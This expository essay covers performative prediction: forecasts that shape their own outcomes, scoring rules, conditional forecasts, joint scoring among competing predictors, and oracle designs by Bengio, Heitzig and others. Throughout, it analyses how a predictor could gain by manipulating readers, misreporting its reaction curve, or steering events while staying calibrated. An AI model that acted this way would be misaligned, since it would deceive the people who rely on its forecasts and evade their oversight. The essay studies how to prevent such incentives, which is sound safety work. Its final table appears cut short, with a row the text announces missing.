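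The remedy Boeken and colleagues propose follows from the split in the bank table. The predictor gains by reducing the event's uncertainty, so the operators should score only the squared error, (q − f(q))², which the paper calls the divergence. The operators don't know f(q), but they can estimate the divergence without bias if they see at least two outcomes for the same forecast.

Suppose that two similar banks receive the same forecast q and that each fails or survives independently of the other. Write y₁ and y₂ for the outcomes, with 1 for a failure. For two outcomes, the estimate that Boeken and colleagues give for the Brier score simplifies to

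(q − y₁)(q − y₂).

The penalty averages (q − f(q))² because the two outcomes are independent and each averages f(q). Announcing 0 now has an expected penalty of 0.0025, and announcing 0.125 has an expected penalty of 0. The penalty is very noisy and can be negative, but the noise doesn't change which announcement is best on average.

This is the cleanest solution to the incentive problem, and unlike any ordinary scoring rule, it works for any number of outcomes. But it needs repeated events, which many important forecasts lack. A health agency, for example, sees only one winter for each winter forecast. Similar events may also be correlated. Two banks in one city may fail together because the same rumour reaches both sets of depositors, and the average of the product then includes their correlation. If that correlation depends on the forecast, the predictor again has a reason to influence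 the event. Boeken and colleagues also assume that a correct forecast exists.

### Reaching a self-consistent answer without looking for one

All these results concern a predictor that chooses the report with the best score. In much of machine learning, the training program instead calculates, after each outcome y, how the penalty (q − y)² would change if q were slightly different, and adjusts the predictor accordingly. The slope it calculates is 2(q − y), which averages 2(q − f(q)). The full slope of the average penalty has another term, f′(q)(1 − 2q), which comes from the report's effect on the outcome. The calculation omits this term because it treats the outcome as given, which programmers call a stop-gradient.

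Suppose the bank's predictor starts by forecasting a 0.05 chance of failure. Banks with this forecast fail 8% of the time, so training raises the forecast, which raises the failure rate, until both reach 0.125 and the adjustments stop. A method that used the same scores but tried many reports and kept the best-scoring one would end at 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues list ways in which the missing term can return. Reinforcement learning often works by trying reports and making the successful ones more likely, which rewards influence over the event. A program that learns the average score of each possible report and then picks the one with the highest average also rewards influence. The term can also return unnoticed if engineers test several training methods and keep the one that earns the best total score. A predictor whose training gave no reward for influence might still generalise badly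 to new questions.

Regret separates accuracy from influence by comparing the predictor with a rival who forecasts the same outcomes without having influenced them. If the predictor always announces 0 for the bank, a rival who says 0.05 has a slightly lower penalty on each forecast, and the difference adds up. If the predictor announces 0.125, no rival can expect to do better. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a predictor's average regret approaches zero in the long run if and only if its average error does. They also showed that the price in a prediction market is close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight, because such a trader gains almost nothing by trying to influence the event.

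Repeated retraining, like repeated asking, settles if the reaction is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two rounds are enough to calculate the end point. The bank's forecasts go from 0.05 to 0.08 to 0.098. The second change is 0.6 times the first, so the slope is 0.6 and the stable forecast is (0.08 − 0.6 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.125. This calculation requires accurate failure rates and a reaction that doesn't change between rounds.

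For stronger reactions, Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, which makes retraining settle on a scaled-down version of the stable forecast. Engineers can scale it back up if they know the slope. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such a penalty is undesirable in a scoring rule, because honest reports no longer score best, even for events nobody can influence. Each round of retraining also exposes real people to another inaccurate model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) examines how few rounds are enough and shows that guaranteeing stability for a wider range of problems takes substantially more.

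Even a predictor that nobody retrains can drift in this way. The forum post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators keep asking a predictor the same question while it receives fresh news, including news of its own last forecast. Each answer takes account of people's reaction to the previous one, until the answers stop changing. This can happen even if the predictor has no model of itself, and it can also happen between two such predictors that receive news of each other's forecasts.

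A forecast can therefore steer events even if nothing in the system aims to steer them. With the nervous depositors, retraining moves the forecast from 0.05 to above one half after 13 rounds, and eventually to certain failure. A predictor that seeks the best score announces certain failure at once. An investigator who saw only the ruined bank couldn't tell which kind of predictor had caused the failure. The original depositors would make a better test, because with them the retrained predictor announces 0.125 and the score-seeker announces 0. Both kinds can ruin the bank, but the difference matters for safety. A score-seeker has an incentive to look for new ways to make the world predictable, whereas a retrained predictor's forecast depends on where it starts and how its readers respond.

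### The case against the self-referential question

This is the main argument against asking for a forecast that accounts for its own effects. The obvious way to check such a forecast is to publish it and see what happens, but a predictor rewarded this way learns to favor answers that lead to easily predicted events. Scoring published answers to the counterfactual question would create the same incentive, as the inflation example shows, but the operators can avoid that by scoring only erased answers. They can't check a self-referential forecast that way, because erasing the answer prevents them from seeing how people would react to it.

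Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can learn about its own influence without being rewarded for using it. They train it on a fixed set of data, and the outcomes of its published answers don't affect that training run. Engineers must not choose between versions of the predictor by their errors after release, since this would also favour versions that influence events. Later outcomes may be included in the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor can then estimate what would follow each possible announcement, and separate software looks for a self-consistent one. Heitzig adds that such a predictor bases its answers on accuracy alone as long as no training signal depends on which self-consistent answer the software finds.

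The reply holds for deliberate score-seeking if everyone follows these rules, but forecasts can still drift between training runs. If the new data list bank failures but not the forecasts that came before them, the next predictor will learn the failure rate that the last forecast produced. This is how retraining moved the bank's figure from 0.05 towards 0.125. If the data include each forecast as a possible cause of what followed, the predictor can learn the reaction function instead.

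The rule against choosing by results is also hard to enforce outside the laboratory. Suppose a newspaper compares two forecasters over many banks. The one who always announces 0 has an average penalty of 0.05, while the one whose forecasts stay true has an average penalty of 0.109. If the newspaper hires the forecaster with the lower penalty, it rewards influence over the event, even if neither forecaster tried to influence it.

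## Can a predictor answer for every possible report or action instead?

A predictor can avoid choosing between the counterfactual and the self-referential question by giving a separate forecast for each announcement an agency might make, or for each action readers might take. These forecasts can all be correct at once, even where no single forecast would stay true after being read. But the agency makes only one announcement and readers take only one action, so the outcome tests only one of the forecasts.

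### One forecast for each announcement

Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the predictor only hypothetical-report questions during training. The questioner grants that the predictor might prefer a different answer, asks for "the probability of event Y if you were to output q", and then repeats the question for other values of q. In the outbreak example, the correct replies for announcements of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.68, 0.5 and 0.32.

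With enough replies, the operators can draw the whole reaction function f and find both original answers. A self-consistent answer is any point where the curve meets the diagonal, though there may be none. The baseline is the reply for the case in which the agency announces nothing, so the operators have to include that case. The curve also gives f(b), the probability after the agency publishes the baseline b.

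If f is continuous, the operators can find a self-consistent answer with a few questions. In the stronger version of the outbreak, f(q) = 0.8 − 1.2q, and repeated corrections swing between 0.8 and 0 forever. The reply for an announcement of 0.5 is 0.2, which is lower, so a self-consistent answer lies below 0.5. The reply for 0.25 is 0.5, which is higher, so it lies above 0.25. Each question halves the remaining range, and seven are enough to locate the answer of about 0.364 to within 0.01. This method finds only one answer, so the operators would have to survey the whole curve to find any others.

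Heitzig lists Fornasiere and colleagues' proposal under counterfactual questions, together with the version in which somebody deletes the answer, and objects that such questions describe a world the reader isn't in. The objection is fair for the deleted-answer question, which covers only how people would react to getting no answer. It doesn't apply to a hypothetical-report question, because one of the listed announcements is the one people will actually read. Heitzig's own method depends on hypothetical-report questions, since it assumes that an estimate of what would follow every hypothetical answer is already available.

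Bengio and colleagues require that their predictor learn to answer questions containing do(answer = q), and that no learning signal reach it through the answers the operators release. To teach it, they suggest training on statements in this notation, which engineers could generate from small pieces of causal models. They also suggest staging toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data.

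The predictor never has to solve f(q) = q, because each hypothetical question has one answer given the data. Separate software looks for a solution and, if it finds none, can release the announcement closest to being self-consistent. In Boeken and colleagues' example, where the authority acts only on forecasts above 1/2, that announcement is 1/2, which is still wrong by 1/2.

The ban on learning signals is necessary even though the question fixes q. Suppose the operators announce whichever answer the predictor's curve shows to be self-consistent, then score the predictor on that entry. In the bank example, an honest curve leads them to announce 0.125, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.109. If the predictor instead falsely reports f(0) = 0 and shows no other self-consistent answer, they announce 0. The true risk and the expected penalty are then both 0.05, so the predictor gains by lying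 about the curve, just as it gained by lying about a single number.

Without such scoring, the predictor has no incentive to lie, but its answers may still be wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem, and Heitzig asks how anyone should estimate f for announcements that nobody makes. An agency that has only announced risks between 0.3 and 0.6 has no direct evidence about what people would do after reading 0.95. Bengio and colleagues assume that the mechanism governing any future event also governed some past event. That assumption is safe for gravity but less safe for how the public will respond to a kind of forecast it has never seen.

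### Learning the reaction function from past forecasts

The natural source of evidence about f is a record of earlier forecasts and what followed them. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied when such records are enough to learn f. They consider forecasts about individual people. For example, a forecast of a borrower's risk of default can affect the interest rate, and so whether the borrower defaults. They train a second model to predict the outcome from the facts about a person and the forecast that person received. Engineers could then use this model to predict what would happen under forecasts they haven't yet released.

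The method generally fails if the old forecasts followed a fixed rule. Suppose a health agency tests the wastewater in many cities and always announces the baseline risk b that the results imply. Residents respond with precautions that lower the risk by 0.6 times the forecast, from b to 0.4b. The records would look the same if nobody read the forecasts and the tests overstated a true risk of 0.4b. But if the agency had announced 0 in a city whose tests implied 0.8, the risk would have been 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.32 under the second. More records of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because the agency never gave different forecasts to cities with the same test results.

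Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records do contain the answer. The simplest is that the forecasts include random noise, so that similar people receive different forecasts. In their simulations, a small amount of noise was enough. But a lender who added noise to credit scores would be setting interest rates partly at random, which they say current regulation doesn't permit.

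It can also help if the forecasting rule is more complicated than the process it predicts. If an outcome rises in a straight line with income, but the forecast also depends on the square of income, any curvature in the outcomes must come from the forecast. Engineers can use this only if they know that the direct effect of income is a straight line. The remaining case is a forecast with only a few possible values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical but receive different labels, so comparing them shows the label's effect. The result applies to people far from the cut-off only if the label has the same effect on everyone.

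The experiments used census data on income, with simulated effects of known strength added. When the old forecasts followed a fixed linear rule, a model that took the forecast as an input did worse than one that ignored it. In each of the three favourable situations, the model that took the forecast as an input did as well as a model trained directly on outcomes under the new forecasts. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that real reactions have the convenient form used in the simulations.

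The theory also assumes that the forecast for one person doesn't affect anyone else. That may be roughly true of borrowers, but it is false of depositors, who run on a bank because they expect others to do so. A city that receives one public forecast each winter also provides very few records. Even where the method suits the problem, somebody must have saved the forecasts alongside the outcomes, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include the forecasts.

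### One forecast for each action

A conditional forecast gives a prediction for each possible action. Boeken (2026) points out in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* that forecasts of global temperature influence policy, which in turn influences temperature. Climate scientists therefore publish a separate projection for each of several emissions scenarios. If a forecast affects an event only by changing what people do, it can't change what happens under a given action, which is what each conditional prediction describes.

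Boeken and colleagues proved when this works, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including one from the forecast to whatever it influences. The forecast stops affecting its target exactly when the conditions named in the forecast block every path from it to the outcome. The target is then forecast-invariant, and its only correct forecast is the ordinary probability of the event given the action. If a path stays open, the diagram alone can't guarantee that a correct forecast exists, although one may still exist in a particular case, as in the outbreak example.

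This solves the problem of the authority that acts on forecasts above 1/2. The predictor reports that many infections are certain without social distancing and that distancing is certain to prevent them. The authority compares the two forecasts and imposes distancing, and the infections don't occur. Both forecasts are correct, and they would have been equally correct if the authority had done nothing. The single forecast failed because the predictor also had to predict the authority's decision, which depended on the forecast itself.

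Conditional forecasts can also stop the drift that retraining causes. If engineers train a model on outcomes sorted by action, and the target is forecast-invariant, the model learns the same probabilities whichever forecast was in use when they collected the data. One round of training is then enough to learn the probabilities for every action in the data.

Even when a predictor gives a separate forecast for each action, those forecasts can still affect the outcomes they predict. A mayor may receive one forecast for closing the schools and another for keeping them open, but residents also read the forecasts and adjust their behaviour. Suppose that with the schools closed, a forecast of q leads to a risk of 0.5 − 0.3q. The forecast for closure is then itself self-referential, with a self-consistent answer of about 0.38. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who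 asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. A prediction that they won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap. Describing each action in more detail reduces the forecast's influence, but the list of actions grows quickly.

A hidden cause of both the action and the outcome can also make the risk given an action depend on the forecast. Suppose the mayor closes the schools partly because of hospital admissions that the predictor can't see. If she closes them after a mild forecast, the admissions were probably alarming, so the risk given closure is higher after a mild forecast than after a severe one. The guarantee holds only if nothing outside the named conditions influences both the action and the outcome.

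A conditional forecast is most useful to the person who chooses the action. A vaccine company that wants to know how many people will fall ill still needs the probability of each action. Since the forecast influences which action the mayor takes, the company has to ask the self-referential question about her decision.

### Why the better action can look worse

With conditional forecasts, a predictor no longer gains by manipulating readers to push the event towards its forecast, but it can now gain by manipulating them to influence which of its forecasts is tested against the outcome.

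Hudson imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As with the authority's rule, no single forecast is correct. A predictor that optimized its score would forecast exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care.

Suppose the hospital asks for two forecasts instead, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the option with the lower risk. The table compares the possible reports under the Brier score, using 95% as an example of a false entry.

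| Report | Extra care? | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast of 70% | No | 90 | 0.13 |
| Honest pair: 90% without, 20% with | Yes | 20 | 0.16 |
| False pair: 90% without, 95% with | No | 90 | 0.09 |

The false pair has the lowest penalty because death without extra care is easier to predict than survival with it. The false entry of 95% adds no penalty, since no patient receives the extra care that would show it to be wrong. The hospital can check only the other entry, which is perfectly accurate, and 70 more patients in every 100 die. An honest mistake about the effect of extra care would also go uncorrected if no patient received that care.

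This is a case of a general result that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010. They considered a decision-maker who consults one predictor and always takes the action with the best forecast. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which ones are good. They proved that no symmetric rule can guarantee both that the predictor forecasts honestly and that the decision-maker takes the best action, because the best action's outcome may be harder to predict than another's.

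Boeken and colleagues' method, which uses pairs of similar cases to score only the squared error, stops the predictor from gaining by lying but doesn't reward it for telling the truth. An intensive care unit has enough patients to use the method. The honest and false pairs of forecasts both have an expected penalty of zero, because each is accurate about the action that the hospital takes.

### Choosing at random

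The direct way to test every entry is to take each action some of the time. Chen, Kash and Ruberry found that getting strictly honest forecasts for all the actions requires the decision-maker to give each action some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker also has to divide each penalty by the probability of the action that led to it.

Suppose the hospital gives 95% of patients the option that looks better and 5% the other one. Each penalty is divided by the probability of the option the patient received, so a penalty from the rarer group counts twenty times. On average, these weights cancel the probabilities, and the predictor's expected total is the sum of the penalties for both entries, whichever option looks better. The honest pair totals 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The false pair totals about 0.81, because some patients now receive the extra care and most of them live.

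Getting this information leads to deaths even if the predictor is honest. Out of every 100 patients, 5 go without the extra care, and on average between three and four of them die who would have lived. Withholding the care with a smaller probability leads to fewer deaths but makes the scores noisier, so the hospital needs more data to learn anything from them. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Randomising suits advertisements or menu layouts better than surgery or lockdowns.

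### Paying for results

The decision-maker can instead reward the predictor for the outcome. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that an expert who receives a share of the decision-maker's utility (a measure of how good the outcome is) has an incentive to get the best action chosen. In the hospital, the predictor could receive 1 for each patient who lives. The honest pair then earns 0.8 on average and the false pair 0.1.

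This payment alone doesn't ensure accurate numbers. A predictor that reported a 60% risk with extra care and 90% without would also earn 0.8, since the hospital would make the same choice. Boeken and colleagues therefore add an accuracy bonus too small to change which action the predictor wants. The two options differ by 0.7 in survival, so the bonus can be worth up to 0.6. If it is 0.6 × (1 − the Brier penalty), the honest pair earns about 1.30 and the false pair about 0.65. To earn the most, the predictor must now give an accurate forecast for the chosen action, but its forecast for the other action still goes unscored.

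To set the bonus, the decision-maker has to know roughly how much the actions differ. They also need a numerical measure of everything they care about, which is a more serious requirement because such a measure is hard to write down for a hospital and harder for a government. Hudson points out that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or how they report it. The method also gives the predictor a stake in what happens, which Bengio and colleagues' training rules exclude.

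### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors for conditional forecasts and reward each one with its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The rewards therefore always add up to zero. The decision-maker compares the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best one.

In the hospital example, a predictor's reward is its rival's Brier penalty minus its own. If both predictors submit the false pair, their penalties are equal and both earn zero. But either can do better by reporting the true 20% risk under extra care. The hospital then gives that care, and the honest predictor's expected penalty is 0.16, while its rival's is about 0.72. The honest predictor's expected reward is therefore about 0.56, so the shared false pair isn't an equilibrium, which would require that neither predictor could gain by changing its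 report alone.

Neither predictor can gain by lying if the other is honest. If one falsely claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital still gives the care because it sees the other's 20%. A predictor could get the hospital to withhold the care by claiming that the risk without it is only 10%, but it would then lose 0.64 on average, because most patients die without the care. Making the outcome more predictable doesn't help either, since it improves both predictors' scores equally.

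Hudson proved that this holds generally. With at least two predictors who know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would most prefer if they knew those probabilities. Hudson also proved that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this, and concluded that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

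The competition enforces accuracy only for the action the decision-maker takes. Both predictors could report the risk without extra care as 95% instead of 90%, and neither would lose by it. If the decision-maker wants accurate entries for other actions too, they can randomise among the few actions they are willing to take. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires them to try an action they consider disastrous.

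The method also works for long lists of actions. Lists can get long because only detailed descriptions of the actions block every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome. The decision-maker can split the list in half, ask which half leads to the better result, and repeat with that half. For a thousand actions, this takes about ten comparisons. A single comparison is enough if another predictor first forecasts which action will win and the decision-maker compares that action with all the rest.

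Hudson tested the joint scoring rule in a simulated world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where a decision-maker with random preferences relied on a neural network's forecasts. The training deliberately rewarded the network for influencing the decision. Under ordinary scoring, its forecasts became more accurate for the action taken, but its accuracy across all actions improved early on and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving when that accuracy fell. Under joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision-maker did better.

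In another experiment, Hudson began with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Jointly scoring two slightly different versions of the same network removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than just taking away the reward for influence. The results are encouraging, but the simulated world was tiny, and Hudson names tests with real data as a next step.

The assumption that all the predictors have the same information is the weakest part of the theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that both predictors know that one treatment gives a patient a 60% chance of survival. Only the first knows that the alternative gives 58%, while the second believes it gives 50% and says so. If the first predictor reports 61% for the alternative, the hospital chooses it. The first predictor's squared error is 0.0009 and the second's is 0.0064, so the first gains 0.0055 on average,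 whereas it would have gained nothing by reporting honestly. The patient's chance of survival falls by two percentage points. Hudson considers the assumption less of a problem when both predictors are versions of one model. The simulated networks stayed honest despite small differences between them, but rival companies with private data would be a harder test.

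## Who should choose when several answers would each come true?

In Heitzig's startup example, the founder's company will probably fail if the oracle announces a 0.1 chance of success and probably succeed if it announces 0.9. Either forecast would come true if announced, so whoever picks between them largely decides whether the company survives.

Accuracy can't settle the choice. A self-consistent answer q has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. The bank run example of Oesterheld and colleagues has the same tie. The startup's third self-consistent answer, the unstable 0.8, has a penalty of 0.16. Scoring only the squared difference between the answer and the resulting probability doesn't help, because that difference is zero for all three answers.

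When one answer does score better on accuracy, the reason has nothing to do with the founder's interests. If the optimistic answer were 0.88 instead of 0.9, its penalty would be about 0.106, and 0.1 would score better only because the company's failure would be a little easier to predict than its success.

Economists encountered this problem in the late 1970s, when they applied rational expectations to models with significant dynamics and found that the models didn't determine a single set of expectations. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) traces the problem to Grunberg and Modigliani's use of fixed points. *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* (2026) treats it as normal for macroeconomic models in which people look ahead, and as the reason these models need an explicit selection rule. One such rule excludes solutions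 in which some quantity grows without limit. A similar rule for the startup could exclude 0.8 as unstable, but 0.1 and 0.9 would both remain. The oracle's choice also helps bring about the outcome it predicts, whereas an economist who picks the wrong solution only misdescribes an economy.

### Steering with correct forecasts

Bengio and colleagues describe a process that a predictor could steer without ever making a wrong forecast. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the predictor announces the probability that it will go up. Any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true.

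Suppose a predictor announces 3/4 whenever the number is below 50 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The number then moves towards 50 by half a step on average. If it starts at zero, it arrives after about 100 steps and stays nearby. An inspector would find the predictor's record perfectly calibrated. The Brier score wouldn't discourage the steering either, because announcements of 1/4 and 3/4 have the same expected penalty.

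Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by requiring the training process to treat futures alike when the predictor's prior beliefs don't distinguish between them. In this example, up and down are mirror images. A predictor that respected the symmetry could pull the number towards 50 on one side of zero only if it pulled equally towards −50 on the other side, so it couldn't steer the number to 50 from every starting point. It could still steer it to zero, which is its own mirror image. They add that the strength of the protection depends on the number of such symmetries, which they don't analyse.

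### Leaving the choice to separate software

Bengio and colleagues give the choice among self-consistent answers to the software that releases the predictor's estimates. A released number q should satisfy

q = Q(event | do(answer = q)),

where Q is the predictor's own estimate. The number is thus one that the predictor would still endorse after taking account of its release. It may nevertheless turn out wrong if the predictor has misjudged its readers, since the condition compares q with an estimate of the reaction function and not with the function itself.

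If several numbers satisfy the condition, the software chooses between them using criteria that the designers wrote down in advance and others can audit. The designers may use measures such as fit to the training data, calibration on past data, or the size of the mismatch between q and the estimate. They may also tell the software to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of a harmful event. In the founder's case, only this last criterion can distinguish the two answers, because both come from the same predictor, with the same record, and both have a mismatch of zero. If the designers named the startup's failure as the harmful event, the software releases 0.9.

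The software withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set limit or more. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If the founder gets no answer, the startup fails with probability 0.6, or 0.41 in log-odds. Announcing a 0.1 chance of success raises the probability of failure to 0.9, or 2.20 in log-odds, an increase of 1.79. With a limit of 1, the software would withhold that answer even if no other self-consistent answer existed. An answer of 0.9 passes the test because it makes failure less likely.

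When no number satisfies the condition, the fallback is to release one with approximately the smallest mismatch, and the choice of number can affect someone's future. It matters for the student whose counsellor can raise her chance of graduating from 0.65 to 0.75, but helps only if the forecast is below 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 is wrong by 0.05, and a forecast of 0.6999 is wrong by 0.0501. A rule that strictly minimises the mismatch would release 0.7, and she would get no help. Her chance of graduating would be ten percentage points lower because of a difference in accuracy too small to measure. Because Bengio and colleagues ask only for an approximate minimum, designers could use the harm criterion to settle such near-ties too.

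### Is it wrong to prefer the less harmful answer?

Choosing 0.9 because it leads to a better outcome is steering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the software that checks for harm intentionally sensitive to consequences. They defend the design by saying that the goal is written where people can inspect it and that the predictor's training never rewards it.

Designers could instead build the goal into the predictor. Perdomo mentions that a loss function can reward a predictor for the outcome it brings about, for instance by falling whenever the event happens. A predictor trained this way on startups would be rewarded for announcing whatever forecast made them succeed, even a false one. By contrast, the software in Bengio and colleagues' design uses harm only to choose among numbers that have already passed the test for truth, or to withhold one.

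It is also unclear what it would mean for the predictor not to steer here. Announcing 0.1 steers the company towards failure, and silence leaves it with a 40% chance of success. Tossing a coin between 0.1 and 0.9 would favour neither outcome, but half of all founders in this position, selected at random, would then receive a forecast that made failure likely.

In some settings, people want a forecaster to steer them toward one outcome. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) studies an assistant that forecasts only the total of what users will do. The paper proves that a self-fulfilling forecasting policy exists, and that at its best the assistant can help users settle on one equilibrium, in which each person's choice is best given what they expect of the others. This is harder if all the users are alike, because they react to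 the same forecast in the same way. Someone who only wants to avoid a crowd probably won't mind that the forecast led users to one workable arrangement out of several.

The founder's case is harder because the people involved want different things, and the definition of harm can reverse which forecast the software releases. Suppose investors put in 10 million euros after reading 0.9 but only 1 million after reading 0.1, and lose it all if the company fails. If the designers define harm as investors losing more than 5 million, the probability of harm is 0.1 if the software announces 0.9 and zero if it announces 0.1. The same software now releases 0.1, and the company probably fails.

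Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people and don't claim to have solved it. They say that a definition that held up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think theirs needn't be perfect, because it affects only the software and their analysis of the system, not the predictor's training. This is somewhat reassuring if the software only blocks dangerous answers, but less so if it also chooses between answers that would each come true, because an omission in the definition can then change what happens to the people who read the answer.

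Even if a rule looks acceptable for each answer, its effects may also add up. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases, each within the limit for harm, could together have a large effect, so they need a separate assumption about the whole sequence. The example of the number drifting towards 50 shows why auditors should look at more than individual forecasts.

Openly preferring less harm is therefore easier to defend than the alternatives, if the people who bear the consequences have a say in what counts as harm. The oracle could also give both numbers to the founder and let her decide which to publish. She would choose 0.9, and it would come true, but her investors might reasonably object that the person asking for their money had picked the forecast. Publishing both numbers would be a different announcement, and people would react to it differently.

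### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig worries that an oracle could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to pick among several self-consistent answers, so he proposes removing the choice. A rule fixed in advance determines a credal set (a set of probabilities instead of a single number), and the oracle reports that set.

The reaction function now has to cover sets as well as numbers. For a set C, f(C) is the probability of the event once people have read C. A set with one number is an ordinary forecast. The reaction to the empty set, f(∅), is the baseline.

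Requiring only that f(C) be one of the probabilities in C is too weak, because the oracle would still have to choose among several sets. The set of all probabilities, [0, 1], always meets this condition, and in the startup example so do the one-number sets {0.1}, {0.8} and {0.9}.

Heitzig's condition, strong self-consistency, considers the reaction to every subset of C, including the empty one. C must contain all these reactions and nothing else:

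C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Even if readers take only part of the report seriously, the resulting probability is still in the report. The set {0.1} no longer qualifies, because the reaction to its empty subset is 0.4, which {0.1} doesn't contain. For the same reason, every strongly self-consistent set includes the baseline. If the forecast has no influence, every reaction is the same number, so the only set that qualifies contains just that number, and the oracle gives an ordinary forecast.

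### Why a smallest set exists

Heitzig defines an operator F that takes a set C and returns the reactions to all its subsets. A set is strongly self-consistent if F leaves it unchanged. F includes the reactions to all subsets so that it is monotone. Enlarging C keeps all its existing subsets, so it can never remove anything from F(C). The reaction to C alone, f(C), isn't monotone, because people who read a wider range may react completely differently.

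The Knaster–Tarski theorem applies to monotone operators on sets just as it does to reaction functions that never fall. Let M be the set of numbers common to every set C with F(C) ⊆ C. At least one such C exists, since [0, 1] qualifies. M is part of each C, so F(M) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. This holds for every C, so F(M) ⊆ M. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is one of the sets C, and M ⊆ F(M). Therefore F(M) = M. Every strongly self-consistent set is also one of the sets C, so M is the smallest strongly self-consistent set.

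The proof doesn't require f to be continuous, so an answer exists even when no single number would come true. The rule also needs no information about which outcome anyone prefers.

The oracle can calculate M by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first round gives the baseline. The second adds the reaction to announcing the baseline. The third adds the reactions to announcing that second number alone and to announcing both. Over the first five rounds, the set can have up to 1, 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 members, so the calculation soon becomes impractical without some restriction. The numbers may also approach a limit that no round reaches. Heitzig therefore adds such limits to the set and proves that this gives the smallest set that includes its own limits, as long as a slightly different announcement produces only a slightly different reaction.

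### The bank as an interval

The calculation is much simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. The answer then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that repeated asking would reach from there. Heitzig's proof assumes that:

- the reaction to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises;
- the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the single numbers in it, a condition that Heitzig calls no overshoot.

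For the bank, where f(q) = 0.05 + 0.6q, the oracle begins with the baseline of 0.05. Announcing it would raise the risk to 0.08, so the interval grows to [0.05, 0.08]. Announcing 0.08 would raise the risk to 0.098, which extends the interval to [0.05, 0.098]. The upper end then rises to 0.109, then to 0.115, and approaches 0.125.

The result, [0.05, 0.125], passes the test. If depositors read a number in this interval, the resulting risk is between 0.08 and 0.125, and the interval extends below 0.08 to include the baseline. A shorter interval such as [0.05, 0.1] fails because announcing 0.1 would lead to a risk of 0.11.

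The interval's lower end is the counterfactual forecast and its upper end is the self-referential one. A reader who wants both may like that, but it is hard to reconcile with Heitzig's complaint that a counterfactual forecast describes a world the reader isn't in. Once depositors have read the interval, the risk is at least 0.08. The interval includes lower values only because the rule counts silence as one of the possible reactions.

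The outbreak doesn't satisfy the conditions, because the risk falls as the forecast rises. Heitzig has a separate result for reactions that follow a straight line and depend only on the middle of the announced range. In that case, the answer is the shortest interval that contains the baseline and all its repeated corrections. For the outbreak, these values are 0.8, 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and so on, so the interval is [0.32, 0.8]. The self-consistent answer of 0.5 is inside, but the reported interval doesn't distinguish it from the other values.

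In practice the oracle would report a limited number of decimal places. Heitzig shows that if it rounds the ends of the interval outwards at each step, the calculation eventually stops and the resulting interval is never narrower than the exact one. With two decimals, the bank's interval becomes [0.05, 0.13].

### The startup as a set

To apply the method to the startup, Heitzig has to assume how people react to a range of forecasts. In the example they respond to its midpoint m, but uncertainty unsettles them and draws the result back towards the baseline of 0.4. If w is the width of the range, the reaction is

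f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The first round gives 0.40. The second adds 0.31, the probability of success after an announcement of 0.40. The third adds 0.23, the probability after announcing 0.31 alone, and 0.27, the probability after announcing 0.40 and 0.31 together. As the rounds continue, the numbers fill the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with separate points scattered between there and 0.40. Heitzig calls the result fractured and awkward to report. It includes the pessimistic answer of 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The baseline is below the tipping point at 0.8, so the calculation never reaches a much better forecast that would also come true.

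Heitzig also offers a more even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the startup, this set is the interval [0.10, 0.90].

The table shows what would happen to the startup after each possible report. The figure for the fractured set follows from Heitzig's formula, with a midpoint of 0.25 and a width of 0.3.

| Report | Probability of success |
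|---|---|
| No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
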